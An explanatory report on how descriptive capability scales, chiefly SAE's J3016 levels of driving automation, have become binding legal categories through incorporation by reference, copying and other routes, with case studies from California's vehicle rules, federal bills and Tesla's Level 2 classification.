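# How descriptive scales of AI capability become binding legal categories

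## Descriptive scales, legal categories and the ways the one becomes the other

Engineers, companies and researchers have written many scales to describe what AI systems can do. Car engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. AI developers publish safety levels that match precautions to a model's abilities, and researchers have proposed levels of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that equals people at most intellectual work. Few of them set out to write law, but legislatures, agencies and contract lawyers needed words for the same systems and often took existing ones.

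A descriptive scale is a set of levels, tiers or definitions created to describe AI systems without imposing legal duties. A legal category is a class in a law or contract that carries duties, rights or exemptions. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI, separates three reasons for defining the technology: to build it, to study it and to regulate it. A definition that serves one purpose well can serve another badly. For example, researchers can tolerate a vague boundary between two levels, but a company facing a fine needs to know which side it is on.

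### One sentence, two jobs

Take this sentence, which is invented but close to how engineers talk:

> A Level 4 vehicle drives itself within stated conditions and needs no human to take over.

In an engineering document, the sentence classifies vehicles. If two engineers disagree about whether a particular shuttle qualifies, the worst outcome is a mislabelled chart. But a legislature might copy the sentence unchanged into the definitions section of a traffic statute, and a later section might require a licensed driver aboard any vehicle that is not Level 4. The shuttle's owner would then have a reason to want the label, the police would need a way to check it, and after a crash a court might have to decide whether the shuttle qualified.

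The phrase "within stated conditions" also starts to matter, because it doesn't specify who states the conditions. An engineer can leave that to the manufacturer, since the point is to describe what the manufacturer built. In the statute, the same phrase lets the manufacturer write part of its own permission. The legislators may never have intended this effect, which came with the wording they adopted.

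### Six routes into law

A scale can acquire legal force in at least six ways:

- Formal incorporation by reference: a law cites an outside document, which becomes part of the law without anyone reprinting it. Philadelphia's building law takes in technical standards from ASTM, a private American standards body, in this way.
- Copying: drafters lift the wording into their own text. Colorado's 2024 AI act drew on a definition from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, as Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, trace.
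- A safe harbour: the law protects anyone who follows a named document. Texas gives a defence to companies that substantially comply with a risk framework from NIST, the US government's measurement institute.
- A presumption of conformity: regulators presume that a product meets the law if it meets a listed standard. European toy makers rely on this for toy safety.
- A duty to obey one's own published scale: California makes the largest AI developers publish a safety framework and then follow it.
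- A contract term: Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

American lawyers mostly discuss the subject as incorporation by reference, which Bremer (2013) describes as a term of art for codifying outside material simply by referring to it. Several of the AI cases took a different route. The best-known training-compute threshold, 10^26 operations, appeared in a 2023 executive order and again in a California bill the next year, with no standards body involved. The legal safeguards for cited documents (a date, official approval and public access) mostly do not apply on these other routes.

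Copying has the fewest safeguards. Cavello and colleagues talked to legislative staff and found the same definitions recurring in laws with different goals. Drafters reused them whole, changed them lightly or combined them, and had little insight into the assumptions behind them. A definition often depends on companion terms such as "developer" or "high-risk system", so a drafter who copies it without them changes its scope, perhaps without noticing. A copied definition also stays the same when the original is revised, so a statute that had copied the OECD's definition before its 2024 update would have kept the older wording.

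### When the cited document changes

Standards bodies revise their documents every few years, so a law that cites one should specify which edition applies. A static reference cites one dated edition, and later revisions have no legal effect until someone amends the law. A dynamic reference cites the document as revised, so the standards body can change what the law requires by revising the document.

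Suppose a private society of engineers publishes Standard 12, a set of levels for automated shuttles, and a legislature wants to use it. The static clause would read:

> A shuttle may carry passengers without an attendant if it meets Level 4 of Standard 12, 2026 edition.

The dynamic clause differs by a few words:

> A shuttle may carry passengers without an attendant if it meets Level 4 of Standard 12, as revised from time to time.

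In 2029 the society issues a new edition, under which a Level 4 shuttle must also detect emergency vehicle sirens. One operator has 200 shuttles with no microphones.

Under the static clause, the operator is unaffected, but problems develop slowly. Engineers and courts now mean different things by Level 4, and the law still permits shuttles that engineers no longer consider good enough. Only the legislature can fix this, and it may have other priorities.

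Under the dynamic clause, the operator loses the right to run all 200 shuttles unattended on the day the new edition takes effect, even though no legislator voted on the siren requirement. This happens whether the change was wise or served a rival that already fits microphones and had two seats on the committee. Conversely, if the society later dropped a requirement, shuttles that the legislature had meant to keep off the road would become lawful.

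Static references do become outdated. *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes* (2026) concerned ten ASTM standards cited in the 2018 edition of a model building code. ASTM had already updated nine of them, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case. Builders must still follow the superseded versions where that edition of the code is law.

As a middle course, legislatures can write a broad definition into the statute and leave the detail to an agency. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a legal analysis of how to define the most advanced AI models, favours this arrangement where the technology moves quickly, since an agency can usually amend a regulation faster than Congress can amend a statute. The ordinary procedure, in which the agency publishes a proposal and answers public comments, still takes several months to several years. The Supreme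 Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so an agency that wants to update a definition is much safer if Congress has explicitly given it the power.

### The federal rules on citing outside documents

US federal agencies cannot choose between static and dynamic reference. Under 5 U.S.C. 552(a), an agency must publish its rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Outside material counts as published there only if it is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected" and the Director of the Federal Register approves its incorporation.

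The Director's own regulations, 1 CFR part 51, *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), limit each approval to a single edition and exclude future revisions. The agency must give the date and edition of the document it cites, make clear that the document is a requirement, and tell readers where they can examine and obtain a copy. To adopt a newer edition, it must publish a notice and amend the regulation. An agency usually cannot incorporate its own publications, because the official journal could then shrink to an index of documents kept elsewhere. In August 2026, *What is the proper language of incorporation?* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition, still required the language of incorporation to be precise and complete.

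These rules are sensible, but they bind only federal agencies writing regulations. They do not apply to Congress when it writes a statute, to state legislatures, or to two companies signing a contract. Much American AI law so far consists of state statutes, whose drafters can cite an undated document without approval from the Director of the Federal Register.

### Letting private bodies make law

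The Constitution also limits how far the federal government can hand its power to private parties. The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the largest coal producers, in agreements with the miners, set maximum hours and minimum wages for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down as "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the people making the rules could have interests opposed to those of the smaller firms that had to obey them. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised scheme in which boards of coal producers only proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or modify them.

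In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court applied the same distinction to telephone subsidies. A private non-profit company projects the cost of the subsidies and adds up the carriers' revenue forecasts, and the Federal Communications Commission uses these figures to set what each carrier pays. The challengers argued that the Commission rubber-stamped the company's numbers. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that the figures could not take effect without the Commission's approval, and that this was enough however rarely the Commission disagreed with them.

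The case did not concern technical standards, but its reasoning applies to them fairly easily. With a static reference, an agency has chosen a particular text. It may have done so carelessly, but *Consumers' Research* sets a low bar for care. With a dynamic reference to a private body's document, the next edition takes effect without the agency's approval. That looks much more like *Carter Coal*, especially if the committee's members compete with the firms they would bind.

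It is less settled whether a private body may enforce a standard as well as write it. A federal act of 2020 lets a private authority, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, propose rules for horse racing and investigate and fine people. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) reports that two appeals courts reconsidered the act after *Consumers' Research* and disagreed. The Fifth Circuit found that the Commission's review comes too late to keep the authority subordinate. The Sixth Circuit found the review sufficient, at least against a challenge to the act as a whole. Petitions to the Supreme Court were pending in September 2026.

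The doctrine is a weaker objection to some of the other routes. It concerns federal power, so a state statute must instead satisfy the state's own constitution and due process. A company that must follow its own safety framework also differs from the coal producers, because it writes rules for itself and not for its competitors. The worry there is that it will make those rules too lenient, which was not the issue in *Carter Coal*.

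### The bargain with standards bodies

Governments use privately written standards mostly because the people who understand the subject work in industry and already meet to write them. A government gets their expertise without having to hire them, and gets a finished document sooner than it could produce one. Congress endorsed this practice in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which pushes agencies to use standards that private bodies have agreed by consensus. The standards bodies pay for the work by selling copies of the standards.

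The most obvious objection to that last arrangement is that people may have to pay to read the law. In 2012 the US government took comments on a petition to require free online access to everything that federal regulations incorporate. One supporter of free access likened expensive standards to filing fees and poll taxes, and another warned of "secret law". The Office of the Federal Register refused the request in *Incorporation by Reference* (2014). It thought the request went beyond its statutory powers, and it feared that agencies would lose the use of private standards and might have to write their own. Agencies must instead summarise the material and explain how people can get it. The Office also declined to define the "class of persons affected", but suggested that the phrase might cover only those who must directly comply, which would give a parent worried about a toy a weaker claim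 to see the standard than the toy's manufacturer.

Courts have since gone further than the regulators. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that fair use allowed a non-profit group to post standards incorporated into law online without charge. In 2026 a second appeals court, the Third Circuit, extended much of that reasoning to a business, UpCodes, whose website shows building standards free to anyone with an account and charges for extra tools. The judges found that UpCodes' fair-use defence would probably succeed even though it had copied whole standards, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. The ruling is preliminary and does not settle how the copying affects ASTM's finances. ASTM said that it had lost revenue, but the court had no figures for how much of ASTM's income came from standards that are part of the law. Those figures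 would help considerably in judging whether free access endangers the system.

The European Union has reached a similar result through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A product that follows one is presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers. In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that such a standard forms part of EU law. It is hard to justify keeping part of the law behind a paywall, and in March 2024 the Court ruled in C-588/21 P that harmonised standards should be freely accessible. Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money?*, calls the decision a landmark. Euronews (2024) reported that lawyers for the two groups that brought the case predicted a "full reset" of European standardisation. The standards bodies replied that their copyright was intact.

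ISO and IEC, which publish international standards, sued the Commission that December. They argued partly that the Commission had failed to assess whether the public interest in disclosure extended to international standards as opposed to harmonised ones (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025). An April 2026 ruling in another case, C-155/24, makes that distinction harder to rely on. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation had asked regulators to check cigarettes against EU emission limits, which depend on measuring methods in ISO standards. The Court held that access to those standards must be free and effective (Baldari, 2026). The EU bears the costs, according to *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* (Clarke-Williams, 2026). CEN and CENELEC (2026), two of the European standards bodies, welcomed the judgment and stressed that it did not affect copyright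 protection.

The objection about paid access is weaker than it was ten years ago, at least for documents that a law formally cites, but the objection about accountability remains. Voters cannot remove a standards committee, and free copies of the new edition do little to help the operator with 200 unlawful shuttles. A company's safety framework raises the same problem, because the company can still rewrite it even though anyone can download it.

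### Three questions for every case

Once a label brings a legal duty or privilege, people have a reason to seek or avoid it, and they may do so without changing anything the label was meant to track. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* identifies a particular danger in stacked proxies, such as using training compute to stand for a model's capability and capability to stand for risk. A developer could then stay below the compute threshold with a more efficient model that is just as dangerous. The best empirical evidence on whether people behave this way comes from credit ratings, a private scale that financial regulators adopted long before anyone was grading AI.

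A definition written for one purpose may leave out what a legislature needs for another. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* uses "governance misspecification" to describe laws whose terms are poor proxies for their goals, either because the drafters misunderstood the technology or because the technology later changed.

A legislature, an agency, a private committee or the regulated company itself may have the power to change a legal category after it is adopted, and the extent of that power matters. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a high-performance computer as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials could raise that number and did so six times within a decade, as ordinary computers kept exceeding it. Eventually the unit of measurement itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls had little or no effect.

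## How the levels of driving automation entered traffic law

SAE International, a society of vehicle and aerospace engineers, first issued its scale of driving automation in January 2014 under the number J3016. It published revised editions in September 2016, June 2018 and April 2021, and the 2021 edition was still current in 2026. The term "Level 4", as applied to robotaxis, comes from this document, which is also used in several laws.

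### The parts of driving

SAE builds its levels out of three terms, all defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic. It has six parts: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other people with lights, horn or gestures. It doesn't include choosing the destination or the route.

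The fallback is the response when something needed for driving breaks or the car leaves the conditions it can handle. A person may take over the driving, or either the person or the system may bring the car to a stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition". If a driverless taxi has a computing fault, for instance, it might turn on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for help.

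The operational design domain is the set of conditions the makers designed the system for. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

The levels follow from who does what:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
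| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, a person must supervise, even if the car steers and brakes by itself. From Level 3, the system does the whole driving task, and SAE calls it an automated driving system. The person in a Level 3 car need not watch the road but must respond when the system signals them to take over. A Level 4 system doesn't need anyone to take over, and a Level 5 system also has no limits on where and when it works.

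An SAE level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can be Level 2 on city streets and Level 4 while parking itself. A Level 3 feature that can pull the car over by itself in some emergencies stays at Level 3 because it can't do so in all of them. SAE also assigns roles according to how the system is designed, not how the person behaves, so someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver of a Level 1 system.

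### "Rather than normative"

SAE's first guiding principle for the document is that it should "be descriptive and informative rather than normative". The document imposes no requirements on driving systems, and SAE's rules make its use "entirely voluntary". But SAE also says that one purpose of the levels is to answer "questions of scope when it comes to developing laws, policies, regulations, and standards".

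These two statements are partly compatible. A definition can specify which vehicles a law covers without specifying what their makers must do. But once a state requires a permit for Level 3, the description of Level 3 determines who needs the permit, and using that description is no longer voluntary. Editors at SAE's own magazine seem to have recognized this, since they titled their interview with the committee's chair about the 2021 revision *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* (Brooke and Visnic).

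The scale has some large gaps as a legal category. Most importantly, a level doesn't measure safety. One Level 4 taxi can drive much worse than another, or than an ordinary person, and still be Level 4. SAE also leaves some boundaries loose, such as expecting a Level 3 system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after asking a person to take over. That wording is precise enough for a taxonomy but hard to apply in a lawsuit. And the manufacturer largely defines the operational design domain, since it depends on the conditions the system was designed for.

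Legal terms also differ somewhat from SAE's. SAE deprecates "autonomous", "self-driving" and "autonomous vehicle", and warns that "driver" and "operate" may have different meanings in law. California nevertheless regulates "autonomous vehicles" and uses J3016 to define them.

### Federal guidance and crash reports

The US Department of Transportation's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, issued on 20 September 2016, made manufacturers responsible for determining the level of their own systems "in conformity with SAE International's published definitions", as quoted in Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, would review the chosen level and advise the manufacturer if it disagreed.

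The quoted phrase names no edition, and SAE published a revised J3016 ten days later. This made little difference because the policy was guidance. The more lasting choice was to let manufacturers assign levels to their own systems on a scale that depends on their design intentions, which gave them considerable influence over which rules applied to them.

NHTSA later used the levels to help determine which crashes companies must report. Its Standing General Order 2021-01 requires reports of certain crashes involving either Level 2 systems or automated driving systems. The order is now in its third amended version.

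### California changes its citation

California's legislature passed its autonomous vehicle statute in 2012, two years before the J3016 scale existed. The statute classified vehicles only as autonomous or not autonomous. According to Government Technology's *Defining the Autonomous Vehicle Black and White or Shades of Gray*, manufacturers asked the state's regulators to adopt the scale's privately written definitions so that they would know which products the rules covered.

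The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has since cited J3016 in four different ways:

- In March 2017 the California DMV's draft *Autonomous Vehicles* referred to "standard J3016" with no date.
- The rules that took effect in April 2018 cited "standard J3016 (SEP2016)" and incorporated it by reference, as the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) records.
- In April 2022 the DMV changed this to "J3016 (APR 2021), as may be revised", in the 2022 version of *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.
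- In April 2026 it adopted new rules that cite "standard J3016 (APR2021)" and omit "as may be revised", in the latest version of *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

California's rules first cited a fixed edition of the SAE document, then whichever edition was current, and then a fixed edition again. SAE issued its June 2018 edition two months after the first rules took effect, and California never cited it. For nearly four years, the state defined an autonomous vehicle using an edition that SAE had replaced, and SAE issued a second newer edition during that time.

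The strangest change is the one from 2022, which the DMV filed as a "change without regulatory effect", according to the history notes in the *California Code of Regulations* (2024). That category lets an agency skip public comment because nobody's rights or duties materially change. The new edition was 41 pages long, up from 30 in 2016, and its main revisions included a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4. This hardly affected who needed a permit at all, since California grouped Levels 3 to 5 together. It is much harder to argue that the words "as may be revised" had no regulatory effect, because nobody could know what effect a future edition would have.

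SAE published no new edition between April 2022 and April 2026, so California's dynamic reference ended without ever changing the law.

### What a level costs in California

California requires manufacturers to get a state permit before testing a Level 3 system on its roads, and its 2022 rules also required proof that they could pay $5 million in damages. Neither requirement applies to manufacturers selling a Level 2 system. Under the 2026 rules, most manufacturers must test for at least 50,000 miles before they can offer Level 3, 4 or 5 vehicles to the public.

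The line between Levels 3 and 4 also affects what applicants must report. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) requires an applicant with a Level 3 feature to report failures that stopped the system from driving reliably. An applicant with a Level 4 or 5 feature must instead report the times its vehicles became immobilised. This is a sensible use of the scale, since a Level 3 car has somebody to take over, while a driverless taxi may block the street.

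California has also filled the biggest gap in the definitions. Manufacturers must describe a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also state the operational design domain and certify that the vehicle can't drive itself outside it. The manufacturer still proposes this domain but needs the state to approve its application.

The DMV, rather than the manufacturer, has the final say on whether a vehicle meets Levels 3 to 5. It may now use "any relevant information" to decide, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage. The definition also covers vehicles "designed with the goal" of operating at those levels. These provisions make it harder for manufacturers to avoid the rules by claiming a lower level.

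### How far one revision travelled

The 2021 edition added terms for remote support that distinguish a remote driver, who steers or brakes from a distance, from a remote assistant, who only gives advice while the car drives itself. Suppose a driverless taxi stops for an object in the road. A person in a control room looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the taxi to proceed. SAE counts that person as a remote assistant because the taxi still does its own steering and braking.

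The distinction matters to a regulator deciding who needs a driving licence. California's 2022 rules had a single category, the "remote operator", who had to hold a licence and monitor the vehicle, whether or not they could drive it. By then the rules cited SAE's 2021 edition, but they defined "remote operator" in their own words, so SAE's new terms did not replace it.

In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the California DMV proposed replacing "remote operator" with two SAE terms it called "more accurate". Companies complained that the proposed definitions still departed from industry standards, so the DMV aligned them with J3016, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). The state approved the revised text on 28 April 2026, almost exactly five years after SAE published the 2021 edition of J3016.

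Nevada's statute defines "SAE J3016" as the document published on 30 September 2016, or "a subsequent version which is approved by the Department by regulation" (Nevada Legislature, 2024). The reference stays fixed until the department approves a newer version, which it can do without waiting for the legislature. This seems a better design than either of California's, provided the department keeps track of revisions.

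| Legal text | Edition cited | Effect of SAE's new remote-support terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada statute, since 2017 | September 2016, or a later one the department approves | None without approval |
| California rules, 2018 to 2022 | September 2016 | None |
| California rules, 2022 to 2026 | April 2021, "as may be revised" | "Remote operator" survived in the state's own wording |
| California rules adopted in 2026 | April 2021 | Both terms copied into the rules |

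The minimal risk condition had a similar history. SAE's 2021 definition requires a "stable, stopped condition". California's 2022 rules defined it as a "low-risk operating condition", which could plausibly describe a damaged car driving home at walking pace. The state's definitions therefore differed from the standard it cited on whether the car had to stop. The 2026 rules adopt SAE's wording.

Copying can also introduce new errors. SAE's definition of the operational design domain, which determines where cars may drive themselves, mentions "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions". California's 2026 version omits "geographical" but keeps the comma, so it reads "environmental, and time-of-day restrictions". The list is only illustrative, so a court would probably still count geographical restrictions.

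### The federal bills

The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House began considering in January 2026, would be the first federal law to incorporate SAE's levels, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. The bill takes Levels 3 to 5 from the April 2021 edition of SAE's standard. A subcommittee approved it by 12 votes to 11 in February, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026).

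Two broader House bills give the Secretary of Transportation control over updates. The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill, would create federal rules for automated trucks and buses. It takes key terms from J3016 and from later editions that the Secretary adopts, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. (Despite that title, only a committee had passed it, by 62 votes to 2.)

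Under this bill, a Level 3 truck would need a qualified person in the driver's seat, while a Level 4 truck generally would not, unless it carried certain hazardous materials or mainly children. A Level 4 classification could therefore save a haulage company a driver's wages. Manufacturers would also have to show that their vehicles were at least as safe as human-driven ones, so the bill doesn't rely on levels alone.

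The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) has a more elaborate process for updating its definitions. It starts with SAE's April 2021 definitions of Levels 2 to 5. If SAE revises one, the Secretary has 120 days to seek public comment and decide whether to adopt the change. If the Secretary refuses, the old definition stays and the department must notify SAE.

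This largely avoids the constitutional problem with private lawmaking, though the deadline looks optimistic for a federal rulemaking. The update clause also has a drafting problem, because it covers the levels but not the dynamic driving task, which the bill defines separately in wording copied from SAE. If SAE redefined the task, the Secretary could adopt the new levels, but the statute would keep the old definition of the task they depend on.

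None of this was settled by mid-November 2026, when campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon the transport bill, as Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*.

### Who can change the levels

SAE's On-Road Automated Driving Committee maintains J3016 and has worked on it with ISO through a joint group since 2018. Representatives from nine countries took part in the 2021 revision, according to SAE International, and Barbara Wendling, a researcher at Quantitative Scientific Solutions, chaired SAE's committee.

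SAE's experts serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. This rule is useful, although an engineer from a car company presumably still knows which definition would suit the company. ISO's members are national standards bodies, and its directives require two-thirds of the voting national members to approve a technical specification, the form planned for the next edition. Writing the levels into law doesn't give a state a vote in either organisation.

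J3016 is easier to access than most private standards because SAE lets anyone download it for free, though SAE and ISO keep the copyright. ISO's catalogue lists a technically equivalent document, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), at 181 Swiss francs. SAE could start charging again, but after the American rulings on ASTM's standards, it would probably struggle to stop a non-profit group from posting an edition that a law incorporates.

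According to the German standards institute DIN (2023), ISO and SAE began a joint project on the next edition in August 2023, and ISO marks the current text as due for revision. When the new edition appears, California will keep the 2021 definitions until the DMV amends its rules. Nevada's statute will still refer to the 2016 edition unless its department has approved a newer one. A company testing in both states may then have to work with three editions.

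## What the line between Level 2 and Level 3 did to carmakers and regulators

At Level 2 a person drives and is usually responsible for what the car does, while from Level 3 the system drives. California's permit, insurance and reporting requirements also begin at Level 3, so a carmaker can sell a system below that level with far less state supervision.

California's Vehicle Code draws the line in its own words, excluding any car whose systems cannot drive it "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". Tesla (2025), the electric-car maker, quoted this passage to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi-like services. In practice the test depends heavily on what the manufacturer designed the car to do, although the wording refers to what the car can do, because SAE's levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and the manufacturer assigns them. Two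 cars could run identical software at different levels if one company expects the owner to watch the road and the other doesn't expect anyone to.

There are decent reasons for relying on intent. The failures that matter may occur only once in hundreds of thousands of miles, so a regulator can't find them on a test drive, and the manufacturer knows best which situations the system wasn't designed to handle. Intent also settles the status of prototypes. A driverless taxi under development usually carries a test driver ready to brake, so it looks like Level 2 to an observer. SAE classes it as Level 4 because the finished taxi is meant to have no driver.

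The line between Level 2 and Level 3 is weak because a company can keep its system at Level 2 by stating that it intends a person to watch the road, and a regulator will struggle to prove that it doesn't.

### What Tesla told California

In late 2020 Tesla began piloting "City Streets", a feature of its "Full Self-Driving" package that steers the car through ordinary streets and junctions. The California DMV had to work out whether this was a Level 2 product or a prototype of a higher-level system.

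In its letter of November 2020, Tesla stressed that the software could not recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones or unmapped roads, among other things, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). EV Pulse reported that Miguel Acosta, who ran the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch, then asked about the "intended functionality" of the final release and which of these limitations it would keep. This was the right question under SAE's scheme, because the answer would show whether the software was a finished driver-assistance feature or an unfinished robotaxi.

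Tesla's lawyer, Eric Williams, replied in December that the company did not expect changes that "would shift the responsibility for the entire DDT [dynamic driving task] to the system", as quoted by The Deep Dive. The final release would therefore stay at Level 2.

Tesla and the California DMV spoke again on 9 March 2021, in a call whose notes the DMV later released (California DMV, 2021). Tesla's pilot had 824 vehicles, 71 of them driven by non-employees, and the company was about to double it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had been talking publicly about reaching Level 5 by the end of the year. Tesla engineer CJ Moore told the officials that this did not match "engineering reality", and the company described itself as "still firmly in L2".

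Moore also suggested that Tesla might move up a level once drivers had to step in only about once every one or two million miles. That figure was Tesla's own estimate. It does not appear in SAE's document, and California's rules did not hold the company to it.

In April, Acosta wrote to Tesla to record that the feature was Level 2 and that Tesla had committed to seeking permits if it developed anything at Level 3 or above. The letter imposed no new duty, but in it Acosta encouraged Tesla to explain the feature's limits clearly and warned that public misunderstanding could have "tragic consequences".

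Tesla was probably right to classify its system as Level 2. A system that can't respond to a fire engine needs somebody watching, and a Tesla engineer told a regulator so, contradicting the company's chief executive. The trouble is that this classification exempted Tesla from the rules for companies testing Level 4 prototypes. Those companies needed a permit, proof of insurance and trained test drivers. They also had to report collisions and file a yearly account of disengagements, the occasions when the system handed back control or the driver took over. Tesla collected data on disengagements too, including video, and used it to improve its software, but did not have to give it to the state.

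The DMV watched demonstrations and consulted experts at the University of California, Berkeley, before accepting Tesla's Level 2 classification. By January 2022 it was reconsidering that decision after videos of dangerous driving spread online, as Hawkins reported in *California is ‘revisiting’ Tesla’s Full Self-Driving beta in light of ‘dangerous’ videos*. The reconsideration did not change the classification. In January 2026, Tesla (2026) told the utilities commission that its system was still Level 2 and that it still had no permits for autonomous rides in California.

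### The name on the box

The DMV had more success with Tesla's advertising. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, points out that manufacturers have a strong incentive to blur the difference between supervised Level 2 and driverless Level 4. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman warns that drivers then stop paying attention. Under the permit rules, a company also has reason to claim a low level to its regulator while suggesting a high one to its customers.

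In November 2023 the California DMV accused Tesla of false advertising. Tesla's website had described a system able to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla invoked free speech, and argued that the DMV had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023).

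An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025 and found both names misleading. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and sales licences for 30 days each. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department agreed about the violation but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

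Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and on 17 February 2026 the California DMV confirmed that it would not suspend the company (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)). In a complaint dated 13 February, Tesla's lawyers had asked a court to reverse the DMV's ruling, alleging that the agency had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled the company a false advertiser (Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*).

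In October 2026 Tesla dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe after German objections and renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. American buyers still get "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

None of this changed the product's level. The ruling in the DMV's favor rested on the finding that Tesla's cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, which was consistent with what Tesla had told the agency in 2020.

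### Taxis with a driver in them

Tesla also carries paying passengers in California, under what Electrek described as the kind of permit any limousine company gets. An employee sits in the driver's seat while the Level 2 system does much of the driving.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, asked the utilities commission to make such services file the same quarterly reports as autonomous taxi companies, covering trip times, locations and miles travelled. Uber wanted rules on how these services describe themselves. Both companies compete with Tesla, so both had a commercial interest in their requests. Tesla objected that the reports would "conflate distinct technologies", overwhelm the commission with data and discourage the use of a system that it said saves lives. It also thought existing advertising laws were enough to deal with words like "robotaxi".

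Commissioner Matthew Baker's proposed decision of September 2026 dealt with permits, airports and vehicles built without driver controls, but did not address Level 2 services (Baker (2026), in *Track 1A Decision*).

A permit lets the state restrict a service, as California did with Waymo two months later. After Waymo's taxis drove into construction zones, the DMV called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere (Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Construction zones had been on Tesla's 2020 list of things its software could not handle. But Tesla's ride service ran on a charter permit, not an autonomous vehicle permit, so the DMV could not have curbed the service by restricting an autonomous vehicle permit. Tesla did have a person in every car who could see construction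 zones.

Level 2 is convenient for developing a system, but a company will cross the line once it wants to remove the driver and save the driver's wages. In August 2026 Nevada authorised Tesla to run up to 5,000 fully autonomous taxis around Las Vegas in the first year of its permit, within conditions the state approved (Nevada Department of Business and Industry, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*, 2026). Tesla's target for letting customers' own cars drive unsupervised had slipped to the second quarter of 2027, and then only inside its taxi zones (Lambert, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, 2026).

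### What the federal crash reports count

The federal crash-reporting order covers systems on both sides of the line between Level 2 and Level 3, though not equally. It applies if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the third amended version, in force since 16 June 2025, "significantly eases" some duties. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash instead of one.

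| Worst result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag going off, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Report | Report |
| A car towed away | No report since June 2025 | Report |
| Other property damage of at least $1,000 | No report | Monthly report |

The change to the towing rule matters most here. A Level 2 crash that wrecks a car without setting off an airbag or sending anyone to hospital no longer goes into the federal data, though the same crash at Level 4 still does. Any fall in the Level 2 count after June 2025 will be partly due to this change.

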